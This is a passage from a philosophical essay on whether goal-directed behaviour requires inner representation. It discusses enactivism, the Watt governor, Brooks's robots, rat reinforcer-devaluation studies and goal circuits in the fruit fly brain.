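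Another response is to deny the first premise. Steiner (2019), in *Content, Mental Representation and Intentionality*, points out that Noam Chomsky does this. Chomsky keeps the term "mental representation" for states with a certain role in computation, though he sees no use for content in explaining them. This may be sensible in linguistics, but it doesn't help anyone who thinks that goals require representation, because a state without content cannot specify an outcome.

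Hutto and Myin also use their argument against sense-making. Kee reports their worry that saying organisms "create and carry meaning" amounts to saying they have content. If a bacterium can get sugar's meaning right or wrong, enactivists must explain content, just as their opponents must. If sugar's meaning is only that it keeps the cell going and the cell responds accordingly, there is no content to explain, but then "meaning" adds nothing to "usefulness".

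Autonomy theorists can accept the modest reading and keep their norms, since starving is bad for the cell on either reading, but they lose an easy route from sense-making to intentionality. Kee doubts that Hutto and Myin's own alternative is strong enough. They put a vast range of behaviour and experience under the heading of "basic minds", and he thinks covariance is a very thin notion for explaining all of it.

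### Robots that use the world as a model

Perhaps scientists could settle the matter by building things that work without representations. In the late 1980s, Rodney Brooks's laboratory at MIT built a robot called Herbert, which collected empty drinks cans from people's desks. One routine steered it towards table-like shapes, and another lined it up with a can. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to reach. When something broke a beam of light between the fingers, the hand closed. No routine passed the can's location to the hand, and a can placed between the fingers would have triggered the same grasp.

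Brooks concluded that explicit models of the world get in the way at this level of intelligence, and that it is better "to use the world as its own model" (quoted in Hutson 2021, *Representation in Dynamical Systems*). He also said that the robot's purpose was implicit in how its routines worked together, with no list of goals for a central process to choose from.

Herbert is good evidence that useful behaviour does not require a central model, but weaker evidence against representation in general. Herbert still had a routine for detecting cans, and Millikan could call that routine's signal a simple representation that describes and directs at once. The approach also suits some tasks better than others. When Maja Matarić, in the same laboratory, wanted a robot to return to places it could no longer sense, she gave it a map of landmarks, although the map was spread across many small routines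 instead of stored in one place.

### The Watt governor

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder proposed an even simpler example, James Watt's governor, which keeps a steam engine running at a nearly constant speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and the arms rise, which partly closes the steam valve. When the spindle slows, the arms fall and the valve opens.

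An engineer could also solve the problem with a computer. The computer would measure the speed of the engine and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the necessary change, work out how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Van Gelder argued that Watt's device does the same job with no representations and no separate steps. He described the arms with this equation:

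d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r(dθ/dt)

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, and the left-hand side is the acceleration of that angle. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, where ω is the speed of the engine and n is a gearing constant, so nω is the speed of the spindle. The second term is the inward pull of gravity, where g is gravitational acceleration and l is the length of the arms. The last term is friction at the hinges, where r is the strength of the friction. Friction opposes the arms' movement, which helps to stop them from swinging up and down indefinitely. In a second relation, which van Gelder left schematic, the engine's speed depends on the valve and on other factors such as the load.

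Suppose the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns at 6 radians per second, a little under one turn a second. The outward and inward terms balance when the arms are at about 57 degrees. Someone then connects more sewing machines to the engine, and it slows by 5 per cent. Because the speed is squared, the outward term shrinks by almost a tenth, while gravity pulls as before. The acceleration becomes negative and the arms start to fall, which opens the valve through the linkage. More steam enters and the engine picks up speed, pushing the arms outwards again. They settle a little lower than before, since the heavier load needs a wider valve opening, and the engine runs slightly slower than before the load was added.

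Van Gelder argued that the angle of the arms does not represent the speed of the engine. He thought that the equations already explain everything the governor does, so calling the angle a representation adds nothing. He also argued that correlation is not enough for representation, and that the angle is not even well correlated with the speed, because the arms take time to respond. Finally, he thought that "standing for" was too simple a notion to describe how the arms and the engine continually influence each other.

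William Bechtel has answered each point. His *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks* (2011) argues that Watt included the arms because the valve had no other access to the engine's speed. The valve uses the arms' angle to respond to that speed, so the relation is more than a correlation. On the delay, Hutson reports Bechtel's reply that a state which misrepresents is still a representation. The arms and the engine can also influence each other while one stands for the other.

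Anthony Chemero objected that someone who wants to know how the governor works will still turn to the equations and not to its representational content. Bechtel replies with an argument from Nielsen, who rearranged van Gelder's equation to give the engine's speed:

ω = (1/n) √[(d²θ/dt² + (g/l) sin θ + r(dθ/dt)) / (cos θ sin θ)]

The angle, its rate of change and its acceleration together determine the speed exactly, even while the arms are lagging. This result is mainly about what an engineer could work out from watching the arms, because the linkage sets the valve according to the angle alone. The valve does not use the other information in the arms' motion to correct its setting for the delay.

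Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) go further in *When does a control system compute?*, arguing that the governor both represents and computes. They think this description is useful because it explains the design of the linkage and brings mechanical, electronic and human controllers under one theory. But on their account every control system computes, including a driver who keeps adjusting the heater in an old car. They also hold that representation needs a user, and that the governor's user is the engine, acting as a proxy for the engineer who designed it. So their argument doesn't establish that the governor represents anything independently of human purposes, though in earlier work they argued that a bacterium can be the user of its own representations.

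The governor can also be described as making predictions. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) derives equations in which the governor reduces prediction errors using a model of the steam engine. It concludes that the model is an observer's description, and that almost any system can be described this way. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes systems that are models from systems that have them, and puts the governor in the first group. These papers weaken the earlier reply based on predictive theories, because a system that can be described as predicting its input need not contain predictions.

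Bechtel seems right that the angle of the governor's arms is a representation in an undemanding sense, because one part of the governor uses it as a stand-in for something else. But it would represent the engine's current speed, and so be descriptive. At most, it also directs the valve to open by a certain amount. No changing state of the governor specifies the speed the engine is supposed to reach. That speed depends on the weight and length of the parts, the linkage, the load and the steam supply, and an engineer has to adjust the machine to change it. The governor is therefore a better example for enactivists on the question of goals than the long argument about its arms suggests. Its weakness as an example is that the target speed is the engineer's goal, not the governor's.

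### Beer's evolved agents

Randall Beer wanted examples that were closer to cognition than the governor but still simple enough to analyse completely. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* describes a simulated agent that could move only left and right and had to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. A genetic algorithm shaped the agent's small neural network by repeatedly keeping and varying the most successful candidates, so Beer did not decide in advance how the agent should tell the shapes apart.

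The best agent centred itself under the object, scanned back and forth across it and gradually either settled beneath it or moved away, rather than classifying the object first and then moving. When Beer switched a circle for a diamond in mid-fall, the effect depended on how late he made the switch, and there was no single moment at which the agent decided. Beer explained this by treating the network, the body and the falling object as one dynamical system. The task matters because, as Clark writes in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, such behaviour looks on the surface like a good candidate for more traditional kinds of explanation.

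But the agent could see the object almost throughout. Beer and Paul Williams later evolved agents that watched one object fall and then had to catch or avoid another, depending on whether it was larger or smaller than the first. By then the first object had gone, so a trace of its size had to persist in the agent. Beer and Williams analysed these agents both as dynamical systems and in terms of where the network carried information about size, and treated the two analyses as complementary. Beer accepts that agents which do more than react need internal states, but doesn't assume that those states are representations. A representationalist will reply that a state is a representation if it carries information about an absent object and the agent uses it for that reason. That seems right for this task, though representation in this sense requires much less than the detailed inner models that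 Brooks was attacking.

### From "not needed" to "never there"

Examples like these can show that a representational explanation is not required. Raleigh accepts this claim but rejects the stronger one, that ascribing content to processes inside an animal is always a confusion. Chemero, although a radical, also prefers building successful explanations without representation to trying to prove that representation is impossible.

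A successful explanation of this kind doesn't refute its rivals either. *Putting Down the Revolt* discusses a well-known test in which a child watches one doll put a toy away and leave. Another doll then moves the toy, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Children under four typically name the new place. Representationalists say these children cannot yet attribute false beliefs. Some enactivists say the children understand other people well enough in ordinary interaction, but have not yet learned the social and linguistic norms for explaining what people do. The paper finds nothing in the evidence that favours either explanation, unless one is already committed to it.

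The four arguments therefore support the weaker claim that some skilled behaviour, such as Herbert's grasp, does not require an inner model, and perhaps not a representation of any interesting kind. Only the hard problem of content could extend this claim to all basic minds, and only if functional theories fail completely, which Hutto and Myin have not shown. The arguments also leave open how much an agent can do without representation when its goal is absent and it has to plan.

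### Can enactivists keep representations?

If the arguments leave room for representation, enactivists may be able to accept some version of it. Gonçalves proposes a compromise based on the philosopher Frances Egan's work, which separates a scientific theory of a mental process from the "intentional gloss" that scientists put on it. Her main example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which the visual system applies a mathematical function that smooths the image on the retina and picks out sharp changes in brightness. In normal surroundings, these usually occur at the boundaries of objects. Egan argues that the function, the mechanism that computes it and the facts about the surroundings are enough to explain how the visual system helps an animal to see. For her, calling one of the system's states a representation of an edge is a gloss, a convenient way of connecting the mathematics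 to seeing.

Egan supports this with a thought experiment about a device called Visua, whose states covary with edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate's states covary with shadows. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" describes what the states represent in both places. A scientist could invent "edgedow" to cover both, but a textbook that used it would be harder to follow and would explain nothing more about the mechanism. Egan concludes that scientists choose content partly for their own purposes, and that content is not an essential property of the state.

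Gonçalves argues that this dissolves the hard problem. If content is only a gloss, nobody has to explain how covariance produces it, and enactivists can use representational models without believing that brains literally contain meanings. He suggests treating beliefs and desires similarly, as useful fictions for predicting what people do.

This is a reasonable compromise for working scientists, who can carry on much as before. But it gives up the claim that made representation seem necessary for goals, namely that the content of an inner state determines which outcome behaviour aims at and what counts as missing it. If the heading that a fly's FC2 cells are said to represent is only a scientist's gloss on their activity, the cells can still steer the fly, but the gloss cannot make a wrong turn a failure for the fly. The standard for failure would have to come from the fly's organisation or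 history, or else from the scientist.

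## The case that goals must be represented

To resist the idea that content is only a gloss, representationalists need a reason to think that some inner states really specify outcomes. Their main argument came out of an attempt to explain purpose without such states.

### The missing goal-object

In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. A magnet pulls the filings straight towards it, and if a card is in the way, they stick to the card. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way to reach her. James thought that reaching a fixed end by varying means was a mark of mind. The behaviourists who later dominated American psychology largely avoided explaining behaviour by its ends. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Texts in Cybernetic Theory*, they reasoned that regular behaviour must have regular external causes.

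In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow used ideas from engineering to revive the concept of purpose. They described purposeful behaviour as directed at a final condition in which the behaving thing stands in a definite relation to another object or event. In the cases that interested them most, signals from that object correct the behaviour along the way. A target-seeking torpedo picks up signals from a ship and turns whenever it is off course, so it can hit the ship from many starting points. The ship is already there to give off these signals, so the future does not have to cause the present.

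The account fails when the object is not there. The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that someone can grope in the dark for matches when there are none in the house, so no signals from the matches guide the search. Israel Scheffler (1959) called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object and gave the example of a cat crouching at an empty mousehole. The cat is waiting for a mouse, but there is no mouse for it to be related to. Nor does the mouse's absence explain why the cat's goal is a mouse, since many other things are absent too.

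One way to repair the account is to define the goal by what the agent would do. The cat's goal is a mouse because it would pounce if one appeared. Richard Braithwaite and others defended accounts of this kind, on which goal-directed behaviour would reach the same end under a wide range of conditions. This works for the cat, but not for an inventor trying to build a perpetual motion machine, who would not succeed under any conditions. In *Teleology* (1976), Andrew Woodfield concluded that the goal has to be found inside the agent. He thought that having a goal is fundamentally wanting something, and that the content of the want determines the goal, whether or not the thing wanted could exist. On his view, torpedoes have goals only in an extended sense, because some of their internal states play a role a little like a desire's.

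### The argument and its weak points

The general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Goal-directed behaviour can fail.
2. So what actually happens does not determine the standard by which the behaviour succeeds or fails.
3. The target may be absent, unreachable or non-existent, so the target itself cannot steer the behaviour.
4. Something already present in the agent must therefore specify it.
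5. Whatever specifies an absent outcome and steers behaviour towards it is a representation of that outcome.
6. So goal-directed behaviour requires representation.

Few enactivists would deny that goal-directed behaviour can fail, since they use failure themselves to distinguish a bacterium from a marble. So the goal can't simply be whatever the behaviour brings about. A cat that waits all night and goes hungry did not have going hungry as its goal. But the possibility of failure doesn't show that the goal is a state inside the agent. The goal might instead depend on what usually happens, on what would happen in other circumstances, or on what happened to the agent's ancestors.

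The point about absent targets is true of cats and inventors, but it's less clear that it applies to everything with a goal. Sugar affects a swimming bacterium at every moment. The cell's arrival at the sugar is still in the future, but so is a river's arrival at the sea, and nobody thinks the river has to represent the sea. The river lacks Romeo's flexibility. The combination of absence and flexibility is probably what needs explaining.

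The serious problem is the claim that something in the agent must specify the outcome, because "specify" can mean two things. The shape of a bowl specifies where a marble will come to rest in the weak sense that it determines the resting place. A blueprint specifies a wall in a stronger sense, since a builder can use it to find out what the wall should be like and whether the finished wall is wrong. If an absent outcome needs specifying only in the weaker sense, the argument gives no reason to expect a representation, and the dynamics of the whole agent may be enough, as the attractor account of failure holds. If it needs specifying in the stronger sense, the conclusion follows easily, but anyone who doubts representation will doubt that premise too.

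Some of the specifying may also happen outside the agent. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the enactivist philosopher Shaun Gallagher discusses John Haugeland's example of riding a horse from Aix to Ghent. The rider could remember directions or follow road signs. If he has made the trip often enough, he can also let the horse and the road take him there, and then nothing needs to represent the route. But in Gallagher's description of that ride, the rider has already decided to go to Ghent. The landscape can replace a stored route but not that decision, because roads lead to other towns as well, and without the decision, arriving in one of them would not be a mistake.

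Gallagher also argues that an agent can get things wrong without misrepresenting them. A mountain may look climbable from a distance and turn out not to be. On his account, whether the mountain can be climbed depends on its relation to the climber's body, and this relation changes as the climber gets closer. This seems to explain too little. If the mountain really was climbable from far away, it is hard to see what the climber got wrong, and if it wasn't, its appearance was misleading. The explanation also concerns what the climber took to be possible and doesn't account for the goal of reaching the top, which stays the same throughout.

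### When a state represents a goal

If something inside an agent steers it towards an absent outcome, we can still ask whether that thing is a representation. Ward answers this question in unusual detail, responding to the philosopher William Ramsey, who asked what job a state has to do in a system to count as representing anything. Ward thinks earlier answers don't carry over to directive states, which need not keep track of anything.

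When a motor neuron in the spinal cord fires, its muscle becomes more likely to contract. Ward calls this kind of state a trigger. It reliably brings about one behaviour, and calling it a command to contract adds nothing to the causal explanation. On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation only if it can bring about its outcome through different behaviours in different circumstances. It must also make a specific contribution, so that small changes in the state make small differences to the outcome. The states of the cerebellum that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball fail this second condition, because many other actions depend on them as well as the throw.

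An intention to get the last ingredient for dinner passes the test easily. It may lead to a shop, a farmers' market, a neighbour's door or the garden, depending on the time of day and how much cash the person has. Its content explains what these trips have in common. The behaviour need not actually vary. A brain state that had always produced the same grasp would still pass if it would produce a different one if the person lost a finger.

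Ward does not discuss thermostats, but they are a good test. A thermostat set to 20 degrees heats a cold room but not a warm one, and moving the dial by a degree changes the room's temperature by about a degree. The setting represents a goal if switching on and switching off count as different behaviours, but not if they are more and less of the same behaviour. Even in the second case, it would represent a goal in a building where the same setting also controlled the blinds and the air conditioning. Ward agrees with van Gelder that the arms of the Watt governor do not represent the valve's opening, because they can move the valve in only one way.

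So the verdict depends on how finely one divides up behaviour, and Ward acknowledges that this is a problem. If beating 80 times a minute and beating 90 times a minute are different behaviours, then a beating heart might count as representing the circulation of nutrients. Ward suggests two replies. Scientists' explanatory purposes could settle which differences matter, or behaviours could count as different only if the part of the system that uses the state treats them as different. The first reply makes representation relative to what someone is trying to explain, which is uncomfortably close to Egan's gloss. Ward warns that the second may be circular.

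It is probably best to accept that a thermostat's setting represents a goal in this sense. Enactivists can accept this with little difficulty, because the thermostat still has nothing of its own at stake. It is more awkward for anyone who thinks representing a goal is enough to have one.

### Describing an outcome and pursuing it

A person can picture missing a train while fearing it, expecting it or remembering that it happened last week. The picture may be much the same each time, but missing the train isn't a goal in any of these cases. Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, here the picture, from its force, which is whether the person fears, expects or remembers what it shows. A stored description of an outcome, however detailed, is therefore a goal only if it controls what the agent does, so an AI model's ability to describe an outcome doesn't by itself make that outcome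 its goal.

The philosopher Mark Rowlands holds that a cricketer's finger movements in catching a ball are representational, because the fingers can point up when they should point down. In *Re-presenting representations*, Gallagher (2015) replies that a real representation can be detached from what it is about, as in memory or imagination. The adjustments involved in catching depend at every moment on the ball and the position of the hand. Someone can detach them by imagining the catch, but the imagined adjustments no longer control a catch.

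If this held for every state, no state could be both a representation and part of the control of action. It seems right about fast adjustments like the fielder's, but it is much less plausible for intentions. Someone can decide on Monday to visit a friend on Friday, think about the visit in between, and then go because of that decision.

### Functions and the source of the norm

Theories based on function try to explain content and force together. Millikan treats a representation as something that one part of a system produces and another part, its consumer, uses. A representation is directive if its function is to get the consumer to bring about a certain condition, and that condition is its content. For Millikan, the function comes from past selection. The function of a honeybee's dance is thus to bring other bees to a particular place, and the dance is unsatisfied if the wind blows them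 off course.

A bee's dance can indicate a place even if no bee had been there before the dancer. Natural selection favoured a general mapping from features of the dance to direction and distance, and this mapping gives each new dance its own function. Function-based theories can therefore allow for entirely new goals.

Millikan's account deals less well with representations that never lead to action. Gallagher reports that Millikan counts even the representation of a possible action as directive, because there would be no reason to have such representations if they never led to action. Gallagher objects that someone may have a good reason to imagine an action they should not perform and never will. Nothing has failed if the action does not happen. A defender of Millikan would have to say that the imagined action becomes a goal only when the agent settles on it, and the question of what settling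 involves would remain.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) relies less on evolution. Shea starts from outcomes that a system produces robustly, in varying circumstances, and that some process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the organism's persistence. The last of these is close to what enactivists mean by norms from self-maintenance. On this account, a rat can have a goal that natural selection never favoured, such as pressing a lever in a laboratory.

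Patrick Butlin points out a remaining problem with such cases. A state that leads a rat to press the lever might be an instruction to press, but it might also describe pressing as having a certain value. Butlin and others think a representation is more directive the more tightly it is connected to behaviour, which looks like the opposite of Ward's view. Ward replies that these philosophers assume the state is a representation and ask only which kind it is.

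None of these theories makes the representation itself the source of the norm. A bee that ends up in the wrong field has failed because the dancing mechanism has the function of getting bees to wherever the dance indicates. The dance only determines where that is. Similarly, a road sign specifies the speed limit, but it would forbid nothing without a law against exceeding posted limits.

This suggests why straying from an arbitrary bearing should count as a failure for a fly. Selection may well have favoured flies that could keep to a bearing, though it is unlikely to have favoured any particular one. If so, a fly that drifts has failed at that general function, even on a ball. An enactivist could say much the same with self-maintenance in place of selection. The two sides would then disagree less about where norms come from than about what sets the particular goal, such as which bearing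 to keep. Representation would be most useful where that goal keeps changing.

### Errors that the agent can detect

Bickhard argues in *Interaction and Representation* that theories like Millikan's leave out the agent's own point of view. Suppose a frog snaps at a pebble. According to these theories, the frog's inner signal is wrong because of what such signals did for its ancestors. But a frog knows nothing about its evolutionary history, so only an observer could detect the mistake this way. Bickhard requires that a system be able, at least potentially, to detect its own errors. Otherwise its representations are true or false only for someone else. He adds that without detectable error a system could neither learn nor pursue a represented goal, because both depend on using error as a guide.

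Bickhard's own theory begins with how an animal chooses between actions. A frog that sees a fly and also the shadow of a hawk could flick its tongue or jump into the water. Something in the frog has to indicate which actions are available and what each would lead to. If the indicated results were events in the outside world, the frog would already have to represent them, and the theory would be circular. Bickhard therefore takes them to be internal states of the frog, which other states can point to, much as one part of a computer program points to another. If the frog flicks its tongue and ends up in a state other than the indicated one, the indication was false, and the frog's actual state can influence what it does next. The indication depends on something edible being in front of the frog, but it does not have to describe it.

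Bickhard's account explains well how failure can matter to an animal without an observer. It seems too strong as a condition on representation, because a person can die with a false belief that nothing in their life would have revealed. The frog's method is also crude, since it can tell from a failed snap that something was wrong, but not whether the fly got away or was actually a pebble. A thermostat meets part of Bickhard's condition, because it responds to a difference between its setting and its reading. But if a lamp is warming the sensor, the thermostat cannot detect that the reading is misleading.

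Bickhard, like many enactivists, derives norms from self-maintenance, but in *Inter- and En- activism* (2016) he objects that enactivism makes it hard to explain anything that can be true or false. Enactivists often explain what an agent does now by its history of interactions. Bickhard replies that whatever the agent has carried over from the past may be wrong about the present, and that anything that can be wrong has a truth value and is therefore a representation.

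### Rats and spoiled food

Experiments on rats provide direct evidence about what animals retain from past experience. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did (*Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, 1981). They then put the rats off one of the foods by pairing it with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, with pressing no longer producing any food, those that had been put off their earned food pressed less than the others.

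This result counts against an older theory that reward simply strengthens a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing it. On that theory, the illness should have made no difference, because the rats never received the food for pressing the lever after they had come to dislike it. A general loss of appetite can't explain the result either, since all the rats had become ill after eating one of the foods. In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found a still more selective effect. Their rats learned to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. After the experimenters made one food unappealing, the rats mostly avoided the action that had produced it.

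Dickinson and others conclude that these rats act on their knowledge that the action produces a certain food and on the current value of that food to them. The knowledge is descriptive, while the value is closer to what a directive representation would supply. Butlin's problem arises here too, though, because the rat might represent the food as good without representing getting it as something to be done.

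The effect also has limits, because rats can press a lever in much the same way for different reasons. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had pressed a lever for food 100 times with rats that had pressed it 500 times. Spoiling the food reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second, which seemed to be pressing out of habit. Henry Yin and colleagues later found that damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, made rats insensitive to the value of the food even without long training. Rats with damage to a neighbouring part stayed sensitive to it after training that would normally have produced a habit.

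In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported that making rats ill after they had eaten a food did not reduce their lever pressing unless the rats tasted the food again before the test. An enactivist might also draw on this finding, which fits the idea that the food's value depends on an encounter between the animal's body and the food, not on what the rat works out from stored facts. On this reading, tasting the food changes how the rat is disposed to act, and pressing the lever is no longer part of a worthwhile pattern of activity.

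The difficulty for this reading is that no food is present during the test. Whatever changed when the rat tasted the food has to persist and affect the right action, pressing rather than pulling. It is hard to describe such a change without supposing that something in the rat connects pressing with that food. Bickhard's point also applies, because a rat that has been ill but has not tasted the food again keeps working for something it would reject, which looks very much like a mistake about the outcome.

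This is good evidence that rats represent some of the outcomes they work for, but it does not show that every goal requires representation. Psychologists in this field usually reserve "goal-directed" for behaviour that is sensitive to the value of its outcome, so by their definition the rats that pressed 500 times were no longer acting for a goal. But habitual pressing can still have a goal in the broader sense in which a bacterium can have one, because the rats learned to press by getting food.

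### A bearing in the fly's brain

In the fly, researchers can both record and change a candidate for the goal state, whereas psychologists have to infer what a rat knows from its behaviour. Mussells Pires and colleagues activated FC2 cells to give flies a new bearing, using 16 flies with light-sensitive channels in those cells and 10 control flies without them. Activating the same place in different flies produced different bearings relative to the blue bar. This makes sense if FC2 cells specify a direction on the fly's own compass, since each fly's compass has its own arbitrary offset from the outside world.

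They also worked out how the brain could compare the two directions. The firing of a single PFL3 cell, one of the cells that help to steer, closely fits the formula

firing rate = f(cos(H − H₀) + d cos(G − G₀))

Here H is the fly's heading and G is its goal direction. H₀ and G₀ are the heading and the goal direction that excite that cell most, d is the relative strength of the goal input, and f is a curve relating the cell's total input to its firing. In the model, the difference in total activity between the right and left PFL3 cells determines which way the fly turns.

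Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, reached a similar account and compared it to a servomechanism, a device that keeps something pointed at a target. In the simplest version, the turning command is proportional to −sin(H − G), where H is the fly's heading and G is the goal direction, with angles measured clockwise and positive commands meaning a right turn. If the goal is at 30 degrees, a fly heading at 60 degrees receives a command to turn left at half the maximum strength, and a fly heading at 0 degrees receives an equally strong command to turn right. The command is zero at 30 degrees and corrects small deviations from that heading. It is also zero at 210 degrees, so such a device can get stuck facing directly away from the goal.

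Real flies turned fast when they were facing away from their goal. Westeinde and colleagues attributed this to another group of cells, PFL2, which are most active at those moments. They stimulated PFL2 cells in 12 flies and compared them with 11 control flies. The stimulated flies generally turned, but often in an unpredictable direction, and those that had been walking forwards also stepped backwards.

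By Ward's test, FC2 activity is a strong candidate for a goal representation. The same pattern leads to a left or right turn depending on where the fly is facing, and shifting the pattern shifts the fly's bearing. PFL2 activity makes the fly turn without specifying a final direction. Activating PFL3 cells on one side makes the fly turn towards that side on most trials, so they are closer to triggers.

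An enactivist can accept the whole circuit but describe the goal heading as the stable point of a loop that runs through the fly's brain, its legs and what it sees. FC2 activity is then one of the things that determine where that point lies. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* raises the possibility that uneven connections give the fly a default heading when there is no goal input. A fly with only a default heading would also correct its deviations, although no separate state would specify the heading. But a default heading could not explain how the fly adopts a new bearing within seconds when FC2 activity moves.

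The data leave some room for doubt. Both teams inferred a fly's goal from its average heading while it was walking steadily. By that measure a fly can hardly miss its goal consistently, but the argument for representation starts from the possibility of missing. The activation experiment mostly avoids this problem, because the experimenters predicted from the anatomy how far apart the two headings should be. Mussells Pires and colleagues also saw FC2 activity drift while the fly's longer-term goal appeared not to change. They suggest that this goal may be stored elsewhere, perhaps in the strengths of connections to the FC2 cells. Flies that were standing still when the activation began were also slower or less likely to take up the new bearing. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a fly can use the FC2 pattern to consider a direction without walking in it, which is the kind of detachment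 Gallagher asks for.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on the premise about absent targets. The researchers blew air at the flies for 30 seconds, and the flies turned to face the wind. Then the researchers stopped the air and suddenly moved the bar by 180 degrees. The flies typically turned back to the direction the wind had come from, and some did so for all six wind directions tested. When the researchers silenced the flies' compass neurons, the flies still faced the wind while it was blowing but did not return to its direction afterwards. So flies can steer by a present target without their compass, but seem to need it for a remembered one. Disabling roughly 10 of the 24 PFL3 cells had a smaller effect. Flies returned to about one fewer wind direction each, as the model predicted.

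*A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* describes a case much like Scheffler's cat. Flies followed the edge of a band of vinegar odour for ten minutes, and the experimenters then removed the odour while the flies were outside the band. For the next two minutes, the flies kept heading in the direction that used to lead back to the band, even when this took them hundreds of millimetres from where they had last smelled the odour. In a related experiment, flies quickly lost that tendency once odour began to arrive at unrelated angles, so the memory can be corrected in something like the way Bickhard requires. Silencing the FC2 cells made flies worse at returning to an odour band that kept moving.

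The flies did not search around the spot where they had last met the odour, so they seem to have remembered only a direction, which is enough to steer by when the odour has gone. But the direction is not the missing goal-object, and the experiments do not show that the fly's brain also represents the vinegar or the food it might lead to. If the fly was after food, that may depend on how following odours has benefited flies in the past, or on how it helps keep this fly alive.

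## Goals as tendencies of the whole agent, without an inner image

A fly that follows an odour may be seeking food even if nothing in its brain represents food. Enactivists who say this still have to explain what makes food the fly's goal at that moment. The fly's need to stay alive is not a sufficient explanation, because many things help keep it alive and it pursues only a few of them at once. People are a harder case because they also have goals less directly tied to survival, such as saving for a house or learning the cello.

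McGann (2007), in *Enactive theorists do it on purpose*, complained that enactivists often referred to action without making clear what they meant by it. They had no account of goals that covered social and cultural activities as well as biological upkeep. McGann found "no easy answer" in the cognitive science literature but made some suggestions for a future theory. One was to think of goals as a nested landscape of attractors. An attractor is a state or pattern towards which a changing system tends from a range of starting points, as a marble tends towards the bottom of a bowl. Barandiaran and Rama point out that McGann raised this idea only in the conclusion, and their own account of goals is largely an attempt to develop it.

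A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom and returns there after a push, although neither the marble nor the bowl contains a picture of the bottom. If goals worked like this, an animal could reach the same end by different routes without representing that end.

### Why a goal cannot simply be an attractor

Suppose a woman sets out for work, slips on some ice and ends up in hospital. If her goal is whatever state she ends up in, she was trying to get to hospital and has succeeded. On this view, no agent could fail, and the main goal of every organism would be to die, since every organism ends up dead. Barandiaran and Rama raise this problem themselves. They also raise the smaller problem that people usually stop pursuing a goal once they have reached it, whereas the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl.

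They solve this by treating goals as temporary attractors in a landscape that keeps changing. They ask the reader to imagine a ball rolling on an elastic sheet instead of in a rigid bowl. The ball's weight stretches the sheet, so its movement alters the slopes that guide it. Clamps and stakes, which represent the contributions of the brain, the body and the surroundings, can also pull the sheet into different shapes. The agent is the whole arrangement that shapes the sheet, not the ball, which only gets pushed around.

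They call a goal of this kind a constraint, meaning something that limits or biases what the parts of a system do. Thirst makes some movements more likely than others, and keeps doing so as the person gets up, walks round a chair and opens a cupboard. It does not cause the trip to the kitchen in the way that one billiard ball moves another. After the person drinks, movements towards the kitchen become less likely.

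This account allows for failure, because an agent can tend towards one place and end up in another. Suppose a man is walking from home to a café when his phone rings, and he turns back. He ends up where he started, but until the call his movements were tending towards the café. The account can also cover death. A rabbit killed by a fox on the way to its burrow was still tending towards the burrow.

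But a marble stopped halfway by a twig also has an attractor it has not reached, and nobody thinks the marble has failed. Temporary attractors therefore answer the objection about death but do not yet distinguish goals from other tendencies.

Accounts of goals as tendencies also have trouble with goals that nobody could reach. Barandiaran and Rama discuss a migratory bird that flies to its usual breeding ground after a change in the climate has made it useless for breeding. They compare it to a musician who trains in the hope of playing at a famous concert hall that no longer exists. In both cases, they say, the attractor continues to shape behaviour. This seems right for the bird, which can reach the place and then fail to breed there, but the musician has no place to reach. The musician's habits may tend towards more practice and better concerts, but they would tend the same way in someone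 who hoped to play at another hall. They seem to be connected with the demolished hall because the musician thinks about it, which is what a representationalist would say.

### How a goal-directed action starts, changes and ends

Barandiaran and Rama distinguish goals from mere tendencies by looking at how goals fit together and what happens when one fails. Their main example is a guest at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. The guest needs both the drink and the glass, but can get each in several ways. The guest finds no ginger ale in the fridge or the pantry, gives up on finding any in the house, and tries a shop. The shop has run out, but a nearby café has some. Back at the party, the guest looks for the glass in the cupboard without success, then finds it by the sink.

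Getting ginger ale is a means to having the drink, which may itself be a means to feeling at ease among friends. If one means fails, the guest can try another for the same end. If they all fail, the end fails too, and the guest has to find another way to serve its larger purpose. Barandiaran and Rama prefer to call this structure a heterarchy, because real goals overlap and conflict instead of forming a strict hierarchy. The guest, for example, wants the drink cold but not too cold, and does not want to wait three hours for it.

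This arrangement helps determine which of several outcomes is the goal, a question that a single attractor leaves open. The substitutes an agent would accept are good evidence of its goal. For example, a walk to a café is also a walk to a particular building. If the café has moved and the guest goes to its new address, the building was not the goal. If the guest is just as happy with iced tea from the fridge, perhaps ginger ale wasn't the goal either.

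Barandiaran and Rama then set conditions on how an action starts, proceeds and ends. It has to start under the influence of the goal, though this influence can build up gradually and come partly from outside. If someone out for a walk finds a 50-euro note, the walk does not become a search for money in retrospect, but bending down to pick up the note does have the money as its goal.

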